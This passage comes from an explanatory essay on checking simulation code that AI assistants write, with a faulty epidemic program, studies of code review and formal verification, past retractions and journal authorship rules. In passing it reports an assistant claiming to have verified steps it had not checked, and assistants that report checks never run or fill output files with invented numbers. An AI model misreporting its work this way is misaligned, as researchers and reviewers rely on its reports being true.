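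    recoveries = recovery * I
    S = S - infections
    I = I + infections - recoveries
    R = R + recoveries
print(R / 1000)
```

From day 15 the program stores 0.2 under the name `new_rate`. The line that calculates infections still uses `rate`, which stays at 0.5, so the measure has no effect. Python gives no error or warning.

The researcher set up the earlier tests before adding the measure, so they all run without it, and the program passes every one. Some would pass even with the measure switched on, since the total stays at 1,000 and the first ten days are right. With the measure on, the faulty program meets the old pass mark of 77–83% for the final share, and a correct one fails it. The spreadsheet formulas also agree with the faulty program rather than a correct one until someone replaces 0.5 with 0.2 in the rows from day 15 onwards. A coverage report doesn't reveal the fault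 either, because the line that stores 0.2 does run.

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Infected on day 15 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Infected on day 16 | 24.6 | 32.1 |
| Infected on day 20 | 19.0 | 67.6 |
| Final share | 12.4% | 81.2% |
| Final share if the rate falls to 0 from day 0 | 0.1% | 81.2% |

The measure's late start cannot explain the 81%, though a researcher might conclude that it does, and an assistant could easily offer that explanation. By day 15, about 53 people have caught the disease and 26 of them are still infected. From then on, each infected person infects at most 0.2 people a day for four days, or 0.8 in all. Those 0.8 infect at most 0.64 more, and so on, which adds up to at most 4 further cases for each of the 26. The total therefore cannot exceed about 158 people, or 16%. The fault is visible even sooner in the trace, where the number of infected keeps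 rising from day 15 when it should fall.

The last row of the table shows the extreme-setting test. If the measure starts on day 0 and cuts the infection rate to zero, the first patient infects nobody and the program should print 0.1%, but the faulty program prints 81.2%. The test takes a minute, but someone must first consider that the measure might not work at all.

An easier habit is to change each setting in turn, by any amount, and see whether the output changes. If the researcher replaces 0.2 with 0.1 and every digit of the result stays the same, the program is not using that number. A change in the output does not show that the setting works correctly. A program that starts the measure one day late responds to every change, but ends with 14.6% infected instead of 12.4%. The extreme-setting test catches that fault only if the program prints enough digits, because the faulty program's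 result in that test is 0.14995%, which rounds to 0.1%.

### Wrong at the edges

Experts can overlook this kind of fault in their own field. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter describes doing so in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, 2026). More than a decade ago, he built the first version of VIDE, a program that finds cosmic voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies. Coding agents rewrote its core over several weeks, and also made the plots and drafted the commentary. The new version was ten times faster, could handle surveys a hundred times larger, and had a more elaborate way of dealing with the gaps and ragged edges of real surveys.

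Sutter presented the work to his collaborators in February 2026. About ten minutes in, one of them said something seemed off and asked about the edges. Sutter answered easily. When the collaborator asked again and pointed, Sutter saw that the treatment of the edges was wrong, and so was everything the program had calculated from it. He had never felt "a flicker of doubt" in all those weeks. He thinks a couple of hours of testing the new method would have caught the error.

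Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, treats the episode as a case of AI hallucination. That label fits badly because Sutter describes a subtle flaw in a method, not an invented fact. He does not say what the flaw was, so we can't tell which test would have found it. One candidate is to run the program on a simulated universe without edges, and then on an irregular piece cut from it. Voids deep inside the piece should be the same in both runs.

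One anecdote can't establish how common such errors are, but it does show that twenty years of training offer little protection if the expert doesn't use it to check the result. The collaborator seems to have needed only a description of the method and some knowledge of voids, not access to the code. It is therefore worth showing the method to a colleague even when nobody available can read the program.

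### Every automated stage passed

Several automated checks can also miss the same error. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, the study of LAMMPS input files first posted in March 2026, uses three automatic stages to put each script into a standard form, check its grammar, and run it for ten steps. An expert then compares the script with a checklist of physical conditions.

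The hardest of the three tasks was to simulate a niobium projectile hitting a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second. Eight models wrote ten scripts each. Of the 80 scripts, 48 had valid grammar, 13 ran, and one was fully correct.

The researchers then let two agents run the automated stages while writing their scripts. This worked much better, and experts judged five of the six scripts fully accurate. The sixth, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the impact task, passed every automated stage but failed the expert's review. It multiplied the dimensions by the spacing between niobium's atoms one time too many, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume.

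The expert found an error that, according to the researchers, a person could also discover without reading the code, by looking at a picture of the system or at its thermodynamic quantities. None of the automated stages compared the system's size with the size requested. A non-programmer could do that by having the script print the system's dimensions, so this failure supports better output checks at least as much as it supports reading the code.

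The study also gives an example of correct code that looks wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 started its aluminium atoms at 600 kelvin for a simulation at 300 kelvin, and the expert accepted the script. Starting at double the temperature is a common trick, because about half the energy soon goes into displacing the atoms from their resting positions. A reader who didn't know this and compared the numbers with the request would have reported an error.

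### Reading compared with running

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models find the same defects in code and in output. They collected 32 short Python programs for standard equations of heat, waves and flow, and made a faulty copy of each. Each copy still ran, but had a defect such as a flipped sign, an extra term or a disabled step.

Eight open-weight models then received four descriptions of each system: the code, the equations, a summary in words, and a trajectory giving the solution at ten points in time. In some cases, the researchers had altered one description. The models had to detect whether the descriptions disagreed and, if so, identify which one was wrong.

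| What the researchers altered | Models reported a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| The code | 63% |
| The trajectory, by shuffling it | 75% |
| The trajectory, by taking it from the faulty code | 88% |

The 63% and 88% figures are for the same defects, which the models saw in the code in one case and through their effects in the other. The false alarms matter just as much. If half of all cases contain faulty code, a reported disagreement raises the chance that something is wrong only from 50% to 57%. For trajectories from faulty code, it rises to 65%. The models also tended to distrust numbers. When the code was at fault, they wrongly blamed the trajectory 21% of the time.

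These results favour output partly because Berman and colleagues chose many defects that made the solution oscillate wildly or grow without limit. The slow epidemic program, by contrast, produces a smooth trajectory. The models were also fairly small, and newer Qwen models were better at naming the wrong description but raised about as many false alarms.

In a second experiment, two Gemini Flash models first judged a program by reading it, then could run it, change it or analyse its output up to six times before giving a final verdict. Running the program helped the weaker set-up most. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extra reasoning gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash at its higher reasoning setting was already right 93% of the time from reading alone, and gained 1.9 points.

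Evidence from running the code did not always help. Gemini 2.5 without extra reasoning scored the faulty copy higher than the correct original in 12% of pairs before running the code and 13% after. With reasoning, the rate fell from 15% before running to 6% after. Misleading comments in the code made the judgments much less accurate. With the original comments replaced by ones from an unrelated program, the version without reasoning accepted only 25% of the correct programs, even after running them.

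A correct verdict could also rest on a wrong explanation. When Gemini 2.5 with reasoning correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation missed every real defect 31% of the time and made a false claim about the code 21% of the time. In one case without reasoning, the model attributed the solution's breakdown to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct. The actual fault was a flipped sign in the update rule. A repair based on that explanation would have changed a correct line and left the faulty one. Gemini 3.7 always named at least one real defect and made false claims in 3–5% of cases. Another language model graded the explanations, and an expert who regraded 20 of them mostly agreed but found somewhat fewer false claims.

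Even the stronger model accepted a faulty wave simulation because the saved output matched the values it expected in its own test. But the behaviour it was testing came from the faulty program and included the effect of a force that should not have been there.

In a test on ordinary software, reading the code worked far better than running it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four libraries with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

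| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |

Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it can miss logic bugs because their output often looks ordinary and the inputs that trigger them may be rare. The models' success at finding bugs may come partly from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs that were public by 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five and Claude Opus 4.5 found one.

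The difference between 11 and 20 is the most useful number here for a researcher. A reviewer who has only the code must guess what it should do, so "From day 15 the infection rate must be 0.2. Find the line that does this and an input for which it fails" is a much better request than "Find the errors in this program". The specific request also gives the researcher a run to check by hand.

### A reading plan for people who don't program

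A short program is worth reading for half an hour, even if the reader has never written one. There seems to be no study of how many errors readers with no programming experience find, so the plan below is based on the kinds of error found in the experiments.

The first things to check are the constants and their units. This is easier if the user has the assistant put every number that describes the system at the top of the program, with its unit and source, and compares the list with the specification. The user can then search the rest of the file for digits and check that there is a reason for any other number. In the LAMMPS study, several models left the spacing between atoms at 1 ångström, a placeholder that fits no real metal. Others entered the projectile's speed as 2000, as if the program worked in metres per second. LAMMPS was using ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value was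 20 and these projectiles flew a hundred times too fast.

The next part to read is the update rule, which calculates the next values from the current ones. In the epidemic program, it is the five lines starting with `infections`. The reader compares it with the specification term by term, including the signs and the order. Searching the program for each name in the list of settings also reveals any that are set but never used, and so cannot affect the result. `new_rate` is one of these, because it appears only once. It helps to ignore the comments during these checks, since they don't affect what the program calculates. For an established solver, software that reconstructs the equations from the input file can do part of this reading.

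The next things to check are the boundaries: the first and last step, the first and last cell, the edge of the map, and every `if`. The most common question is whether a condition includes its limit. For example, a measure meant to start on day 15 starts a day late if the code uses `day > 15` instead of `day >= 15`. The researcher can ask the assistant to list every condition in the program, with one run where it is true and one where it is false, and then check that those runs exist.

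Last, search for places where the program replaces a missing or impossible value instead of stopping. In Python, `try` introduces instructions that may fail and `except` gives the instructions to follow if they do, so `except: pass` makes the program carry on as if nothing had happened. Other words worth searching for are `default`, `get(`, `fillna`, `nan_to_num` and `clip`. For example, this line looks up the recovery rate in a settings file and uses 0.25 if it finds none:

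```python
recovery = settings.get("recovery_rate", 0.25)
```

If the rate setting is misspelled in the file, the code uses the default rate instead. The standard run is still correct because the default happens to be the standard value. The error appears only when somebody changes the rate in the file and the result stays the same.

Some parts of the code need a reader who knows programming, the subject or both. An expert with limited time should review the specification, the update rule, the code that handles edges, and the lines that the coverage report lists as never run, rather than the plotting code. Specific questions help, such as "Does this use the counts from the start of the day?" If the numerical method is new, the expert should also judge whether it suits the equations, because comparing the code with the specification line by line cannot settle that.

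### What a proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover every run at once. Write a for the day's new infections and b for its recoveries. After one day, the total is

(S − a) + (I + a − b) + (R + b) = S + I + R

This holds for any starting counts and rates, so a program with these three updates cannot lose or create people, except through rounding. No number of tests could prove this. In formal verification, a person or a language model writes such an argument in a language that lets a computer check each step.

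The same proof applies to the program whose measure never takes effect, because it has the same three updates. To rule out that fault, someone has to state another property, that a = 0.2 · S · I / 1,000 from day 15 on. The proof of this property would fail because the program still uses 0.5.

Until recently, formally verifying a large program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They already had fuzz tests, which feed in generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into precise statements about all inputs that meet certain conditions,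 then proved the statements for 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The project uncovered the image decoder bug that needed 64 megabytes of input.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that the proofs cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The properties mostly concern preventing memory errors and crashes, so an image library could satisfy them and still produce the wrong picture. Such a guarantee is of little use by itself for a simulation, where the main worry is that the program runs smoothly but gives a wrong result.

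Properties that would help a scientist are harder to obtain because somebody has to state them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their company sells verification, but people without that interest say much the same. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first formally specify how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything its users will do.

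A proof also doesn't cover the software that the program depends on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof. A proof that a program follows the epidemic's daily rules would also not show that those rules describe a real disease.

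For most researchers, the practical use of formal methods today is probably to ask an LLM to prove a few simple properties, such as that counts never become negative, and to confirm the proofs with a proof checker. The researcher still has to read each formal statement to check that it matches the specification, but a statement may be one line long even when the program has thousands.

### When unread code is acceptable

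A researcher who can recompute a result independently has little need to read the code that produced it. For example, if a spreadsheet applies the right rules to all 200 days of a simulated epidemic and matches the program's output, the match verifies that run, even if the program would be wrong at every other setting.

In other cases, it is reasonable to use a program that nobody has read if all of these conditions hold:

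1. Every rule and setting in the specification has at least one test in which it changes the result by an amount the researcher worked out beforehand.
2. The runs behind the result stay within the tested range of rates, sizes and step lengths, and use no line of code that the tests did not reach.
3. At least some of the expected values come from a source other than the assistant, such as a formula, a hand calculation or an older program.
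4. Somebody who knows the subject has looked at the method and at a trace, and had the chance to ask questions.
5. The researcher will use the program only for these runs.

The fifth condition is there because other users will choose settings that the tests didn't cover. FQxI's *Large Language Models Are Not the Problem* reports that astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris's team puts AI-assisted code through the same validation, review and testing as handwritten code. This is a sensible rule for any program a group plans to keep.

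Someone should also read the code if a test failed and then passed after a change nobody can explain, if two programs disagree for an unknown reason, or if the result depends on an event too rare to appear in the tests. They need not read all of it. In an epidemic model with thousands of lines and a dozen public health measures, they should start with the lines that switch each measure on and the lines that use the rate it changes.

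## Who answers for the result

A research group may have good reasons for not reading a program's code, but it still has to put names on the paper that reports the results. If a reader writes a year later to say that the simulated epidemic in the paper peaks in the wrong week, someone has to reopen the files, check whether the reader is right and, if so, publish a correction.

A coding assistant can help look for a mistake in a published result, but it can't sign or withdraw a paper, and it doesn't lose a job, grant or reputation when the result is wrong. By the time someone reports the error, the researcher may have deleted the conversation in which the assistant wrote the program, and the company that provided the model may have retired it.

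The statement "I have verified the results" is worth more from a colleague than from an assistant. A colleague who says it is making a commitment as well as giving evidence, because they will have to explain themselves if it is false, and so they have a reason to check first. An assistant's statement is only weak evidence. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude said it had verified steps that it had not checked.

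The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, relies on the same point when it says that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE adds that the tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), in the Journal of Medical Ethics, agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper but disputes that authors have to. That argument is about who gets credit, and even if it is right, a person would still have to deal with the reader's letter.

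### Five retractions before AI

Scientists had to answer for faulty programs long before language models wrote any. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of a bacterial transporter, a type of protein involved in resistance to antibiotics and cancer drugs. His group had worked it out from X-ray measurements using its own software, which it also used in four more studies up to 2005. According to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, the program had switched some of the data, so the structure came out as a mirror image of the real one. Chang traced the fault to about ten lines of code.

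Some researchers had doubted the structure from the start, because experiments on related proteins suggested a different shape. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof in September 2006, when they published a detailed structure of a related transporter.

In *Retraction* (December 2006), Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from Science. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), the journal's news report, adds that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures. Other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times.

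The five papers could not confirm one another because they all relied on the same program. Running it on measurements from a protein whose structure was already known would probably have exposed the mirror image. Chang told Gawrylewski that he had not questioned the program at the time but now checks it constantly, and he apologised to people who had built on the structures. If an AI had written the ten lines, the same people would have had to withdraw the papers.

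### What journals require

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions for authorship. Every author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically review the paper, and approved the final version. Each must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that any question about its accuracy is properly investigated and resolved. Authors do not have to check everything themselves, but they should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions.

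An AI tool cannot be responsible for a part in this sense, so ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. It warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct, and it asks authors who used AI for analysis to describe this in the methods section.

Journals differ in what they expect authors to have checked. As of May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to name each AI tool, describe how they used it and how they evaluated the validity of its output, and state which parts of the study it affected. An author could truthfully describe that evaluation by listing tests, without having read the code. JOSS, the Journal of Open Source Software, requires authors to affirm that people thoroughly reviewed, modified and validated all AI-generated content and made the main design decisions. An author who tested the code without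 reading it cannot honestly affirm this.

Breaking a journal's AI policy can carry serious penalties. PLOS treats a breach as misrepresentation, and may retract the paper and notify the authors' employer. JOSS may reject a submission or inform the authors' institution if the disclosure is incomplete. Under the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, a journal may retract an article if it discovers undisclosed AI use after publication. These rules change quickly, so authors should read the current version. PLOS revised its AI policy during 2026, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*.

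Some journals also require authors to publish their code. PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy applies to all manuscripts submitted since 1 January 2026 and explicitly covers new simulation code. It allows exemptions for legal and ethical reasons but lists none for code that an assistant wrote. It also makes authors responsible for the quality of the code they share. If the journal learns after publication that access to the code is restricted, it may correct or retract the article and contact the authors' institutions and funders. Funders may also have their own rules on code and AI, which researchers can check in the grant conditions.

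Code can be published without anyone having checked it. PLOS Biology, for example, lets peer reviewers decide whether to look at the code.

### What the companies promise

The companies that sell coding assistants also leave the checking to the user. Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that output may contain serious errors even when its detail makes it look accurate, and that an agent's actions may not work as the user intended. Users agree not to rely on the output or actions without independently confirming them. OpenAI's terms of use require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, including by human review where appropriate.

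Users could not expect much compensation for a wrong result either. OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to $100 or whatever the user paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas, which keeps records of such terms. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. OpenAI accepts a larger risk for customers who use its models through their own software. Its *Service terms* (2026) promise to cover legal claims that the output infringes somebody's intellectual property, with some exceptions, but that would not help a customer whose simulation gave the wrong answer.

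A company writes its terms to protect itself, so they are a poor guide to who ought to be responsible. But they matter in practice. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) points out that the law still relies on them to set expectations about quality, suitability and liability. A researcher should assume that no company will pay for the consequences of a retraction.

### Must the author check every line?

One view is that whoever publishes a result must fully verify the code behind it. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, defends a strict version for computational biology, arguing that researchers should treat AI-written code like a contribution from an anonymous stranger. They should verify every line, understand the algorithm, check the mathematics and run tests with known answers. Auslander argues that software companies' free use of AI code doesn't excuse scientists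 from this work, because code that runs may be good enough for a company, but a scientist needs the right conclusion.

Auslander also proposes that only people who could develop the underlying solution without AI should use such code. A similar test separates help from delegation. Researchers who can verify that the output carries out a decision they have already made have only used the assistant to save time, while those who can't evaluate the output because they left the decision to the assistant have delegated it.

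With full verification, the person who signs the paper can explain how the program produced the result. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues showed that current practice is far from this. Even reading every line does not guarantee a correct result, because the code may faithfully implement an instruction that the researcher worded badly.

The principle and the line-by-line rule can also lead to different answers. An epidemiologist who has never learned Python might write down the three daily rules, calculate the first day by hand and build a spreadsheet for the other 199. They would satisfy the principle, because they developed the solution without AI, but they could not verify every line of the program. Auslander allows code that is technically more sophisticated than the user could write, such as code that splits the work among many processors, if the user can verify it against a reference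 program or benchmark inputs. Under that exception, tests of the output can replace a full understanding of the code.

The principle is the better of the two rules. Authors need to understand the method they publish and have a reliable way to check whether the program implements it. The epidemiologist's spreadsheet is enough for the standard run, but somebody has to read the code for any branch that no test reaches.

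### Software that scientists already trust unread

A common objection to full verification is that scientists don't apply it to anything else. They don't read the source code of a standard mathematics library before using it, or redo their colleagues' analyses. On this view, it is inconsistent to demand more of a program just because a language model wrote it.

Trusting a colleague's code is reasonable partly because the colleague is responsible for it and can explain it. If the colleague had an assistant write the code and didn't read it either, nobody on the project knows what is in it. Co-authors should therefore ask each other how they checked their code, a question they could usually skip until recently.

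A library is trustworthy for a different reason, which is that many other people have already used it. Suppose a fault leads somebody to notice and report a strange result in one run out of 100,000. The chance that at least one report has come in after n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Suppose a fault in a library appears in one run out of 100,000. The chance that it has appeared at least once is more than 99.99% after a million runs by users around the world, but only 0.05% after 50 runs by a single researcher. If the library also has active maintainers, they can fix the fault and tell the other users.

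A program that an assistant wrote last week for one project has none of this history. Chang's software was similar, since it belonged to one laboratory, and its fault survived for about five years. The relevant difference is therefore how many people use the software, whether a person or a model wrote it. This also leaves less to check. If the epidemic program draws its plots with a well-known package, the researcher can concentrate on the dozen lines that nobody else has ever run.

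Even wide use doesn't prove that software is correct. The nine commercial seismic packages that Hatton and Roberts compared in 1994 disagreed with one another, although companies relied on them. The calculation above also assumes that other people's runs resemble yours. If you choose a rare option or an extreme setting in a popular library, you may effectively be the first to use it, so a test case is worth running there too.

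An assistant can produce documentation, tests and a tidy website in an afternoon, so these no longer show that anybody has spent months on a program. *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (Smith, 2026) explains how the Journal of Open Source Software has changed its criteria for this reason. The journal used to expect at least about three months of a developer's work, but some of that work may now take three days or even three hours. It now looks for evidence that research depends on the software or credibly will, and for a history of open development, with at least six months in public for projects that began in private. It especially welcomes projects with contributions from people outside the original team, and excludes short-lived programs written for a single use.

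A researcher can ask when the first public version of any package an assistant suggests appeared, whether people outside the development team have reported faults, and whether anybody fixed them. A package with no outside users needs the same checks as a newly written program.

### Passing part of the burden on

If authors can't do all the checking, supervisors, peer reviewers, automated checkers and the companies that make the assistants could do some of it.

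There is a good argument for making the companies that build these assistants responsible for faults that only they can fix. A user cannot retrain a model that reports checks it never ran or fills an output file with invented numbers. But a company doesn't know whether the researcher meant a recovery rate of 0.25 or 0.2, or whether people in the real population mix evenly, so it could not take responsibility for the published result even if it accepted liability for false reports.

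Under ICMJE's rules, general supervision of a research group does not make somebody an author. A supervisor whose name is on the paper must therefore have contributed to the work, and has accepted accountability for it along with the student who ran the simulation. It is reasonable to expect that supervisor to ask how the student tested the program and, if necessary, to set aside time for somebody to read it.

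Peer reviewers can add a useful check, but most are unpaid and have little time. pyOpenSci, a community that reviews scientific software written in Python, requires contributors to disclose their use of language models. Wasser, Brown and colleagues explain that one aim is to keep volunteers from being the first to review generated code. Reviewers for PLOS can't hand the code to a language model, because PLOS forbids them to upload unpublished submissions to generative AI tools.

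He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes.

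| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra reviews were therefore approvals that left no sign of what the reviewer had looked at.

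The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many defects. It would be especially uninformative for simulations, which can fail silently, because people reverse a change only after noticing something wrong. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited access to AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them.

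*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a broader sample of 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The share of these other changes that received any human review stayed at about 80%, so counting reviews alone would have missed most of the decline.

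Most research groups have fewer people to spare for reviewing code than a software company does. If five members start generating simulations and only one can read code, that person will soon be approving programs they have barely looked at. The group should either generate less code or reserve that person's time for the parts that tests cannot check.

Automated checkers can do some of the work, although LLM reviewers miss errors and raise false alarms. Like the coding assistant, these checkers cannot be accountable for what they approve. Authors can share the checking with other people and tools, but the journal will still write to the authors when a reader questions the result.

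### When the author cannot check

Some users don't know enough to verify a program meaningfully. Auslander recommends that they first learn the method, perhaps with a language model's help, and rely on the generated code only once they have mastered the underlying solution. That is realistic for the small epidemic simulation, whose method someone can learn in a weekend, but much less so for a plasma simulation.

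Researchers who can't read the code can instead find somebody who can. *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture*, written for biology laboratories, advises that lab members with programming experience should carefully verify any AI-generated code. Its authors disagreed about whether to use language models at all, and some were concerned about any use.

Under ICMJE's fourth condition for authorship, authors promise to ensure that somebody will investigate questions about the accuracy of their work. They can't honestly promise this unless they can turn to someone who is able to investigate, so finding that person before publication is part of their responsibility.

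That person doesn't have to be a programmer. In the graphene project, a programmer might have confirmed that the code matched the newcomer's equations, but only someone who understood gas flow could see that one of them lacked the density. An epidemiologist who knows the daily rules but can't read the program does need a programmer. It helps to list the questions you can't answer about your own simulation, then look for someone who can.

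The researcher and the helper should agree beforehand on what the helper will check and whether readers can contact them later. Someone who only reads the code normally belongs in the acknowledgements, with a description of what they did. ICMJE advises journals to require that the corresponding author get written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement. If the helper also contributes substantially to the analysis, they should have the chance to take part in writing and approving the paper and so become an author.

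If no suitable person is available, the researcher can still use the simulation to decide which experiment to run next, since the experiment will test the idea independently. For publication, they can move the problem to an established solver they can check, or report only results they have recomputed by other means. Disclosing that an AI wrote the program does not make an unchecked result fit to publish.

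### What to hand over

Other people can check a simulation only if they have more than the final number and the code. The table lists what an author should provide, using the epidemic as an example.

| Item | What to include | What it lets others find out |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The one-page description, with dated changes | What the authors meant the program to do |
| Code | Every file, including the plotting scripts, and the versions of Python and all packages | Whether the program runs elsewhere and follows the specification |
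| Prompts | Every request in order, including requests for repairs | Where a misunderstanding began |
| Model version | The assistant's exact name and version, any agent software, and the dates of use | Whether a problem later found in that model could affect this program |
| Raw output | The unedited files from the runs in the paper, with inputs and any random seed | Whether the reported numbers came from those runs |
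| Traces | S, I and R for every day, with all digits | The first day on which the program departs from the rules |
| Tests | Settings, expected values with working, pass marks, results, and who wrote each test | Which faults the tests could have caught |
| What was not checked | Unread code, untested settings and missing comparisons with real data | Where to look first |

Some journals already require several of these items. JOSS asks for the names and versions of the AI tools and exactly where the authors used them. The surgical journal PJOHNS, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also asks authors who use AI to write code for the full prompt and the date and time. PLOS Biology expects enough documentation for another researcher to run the code, and strongly recommends a permanent archive that gives each deposit its own identifier, because a GitHub project page can change or disappear.

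Prompts are useful for tracing errors of meaning. If the prompt asks the assistant to cut the infection rate "by 0.2" and the specification says "to 0.2", a reader can see how the error arose. Prompts can't replace the code, though, since the same model may produce a different program from the same prompt next time. The record should also include failed tests and what changed afterwards, because a list of only passes leaves out any repair that nobody could explain.

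Before submitting, the author should give the whole package to a colleague who did not work on the project and ask them to reproduce one number from the paper without help. Auslander also suggests using a language model to look for mismatches between the code and the methods description, as long as a person verifies each correction it proposes.

Authors may be reluctant to write the statement of what they did not check, because it draws attention to weaknesses. Without it, though, readers are likely to assume that somebody checked everything. For the epidemic, it could read:

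> A coding assistant wrote this program from the attached specification, and none of us has read the code. We recalculated all 200 days of the standard run in a spreadsheet, and the results agreed except for rounding. The attached tests cover infection rates from 0.2 to 0.6 a day, steps from a quarter of a day to one day, and populations of 1,000 and 2,000. No test reached the three lines that handle a missing settings file. We have not tested the program on a population divided into households or compared its results with data from a real epidemic.

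A journal such as JOSS would not accept a program whose code nobody had read, because it requires authors to confirm that people reviewed the code. At other journals, an editor could decide whether someone should read the code before publication. A researcher who wanted to simulate households would know to test that use first.
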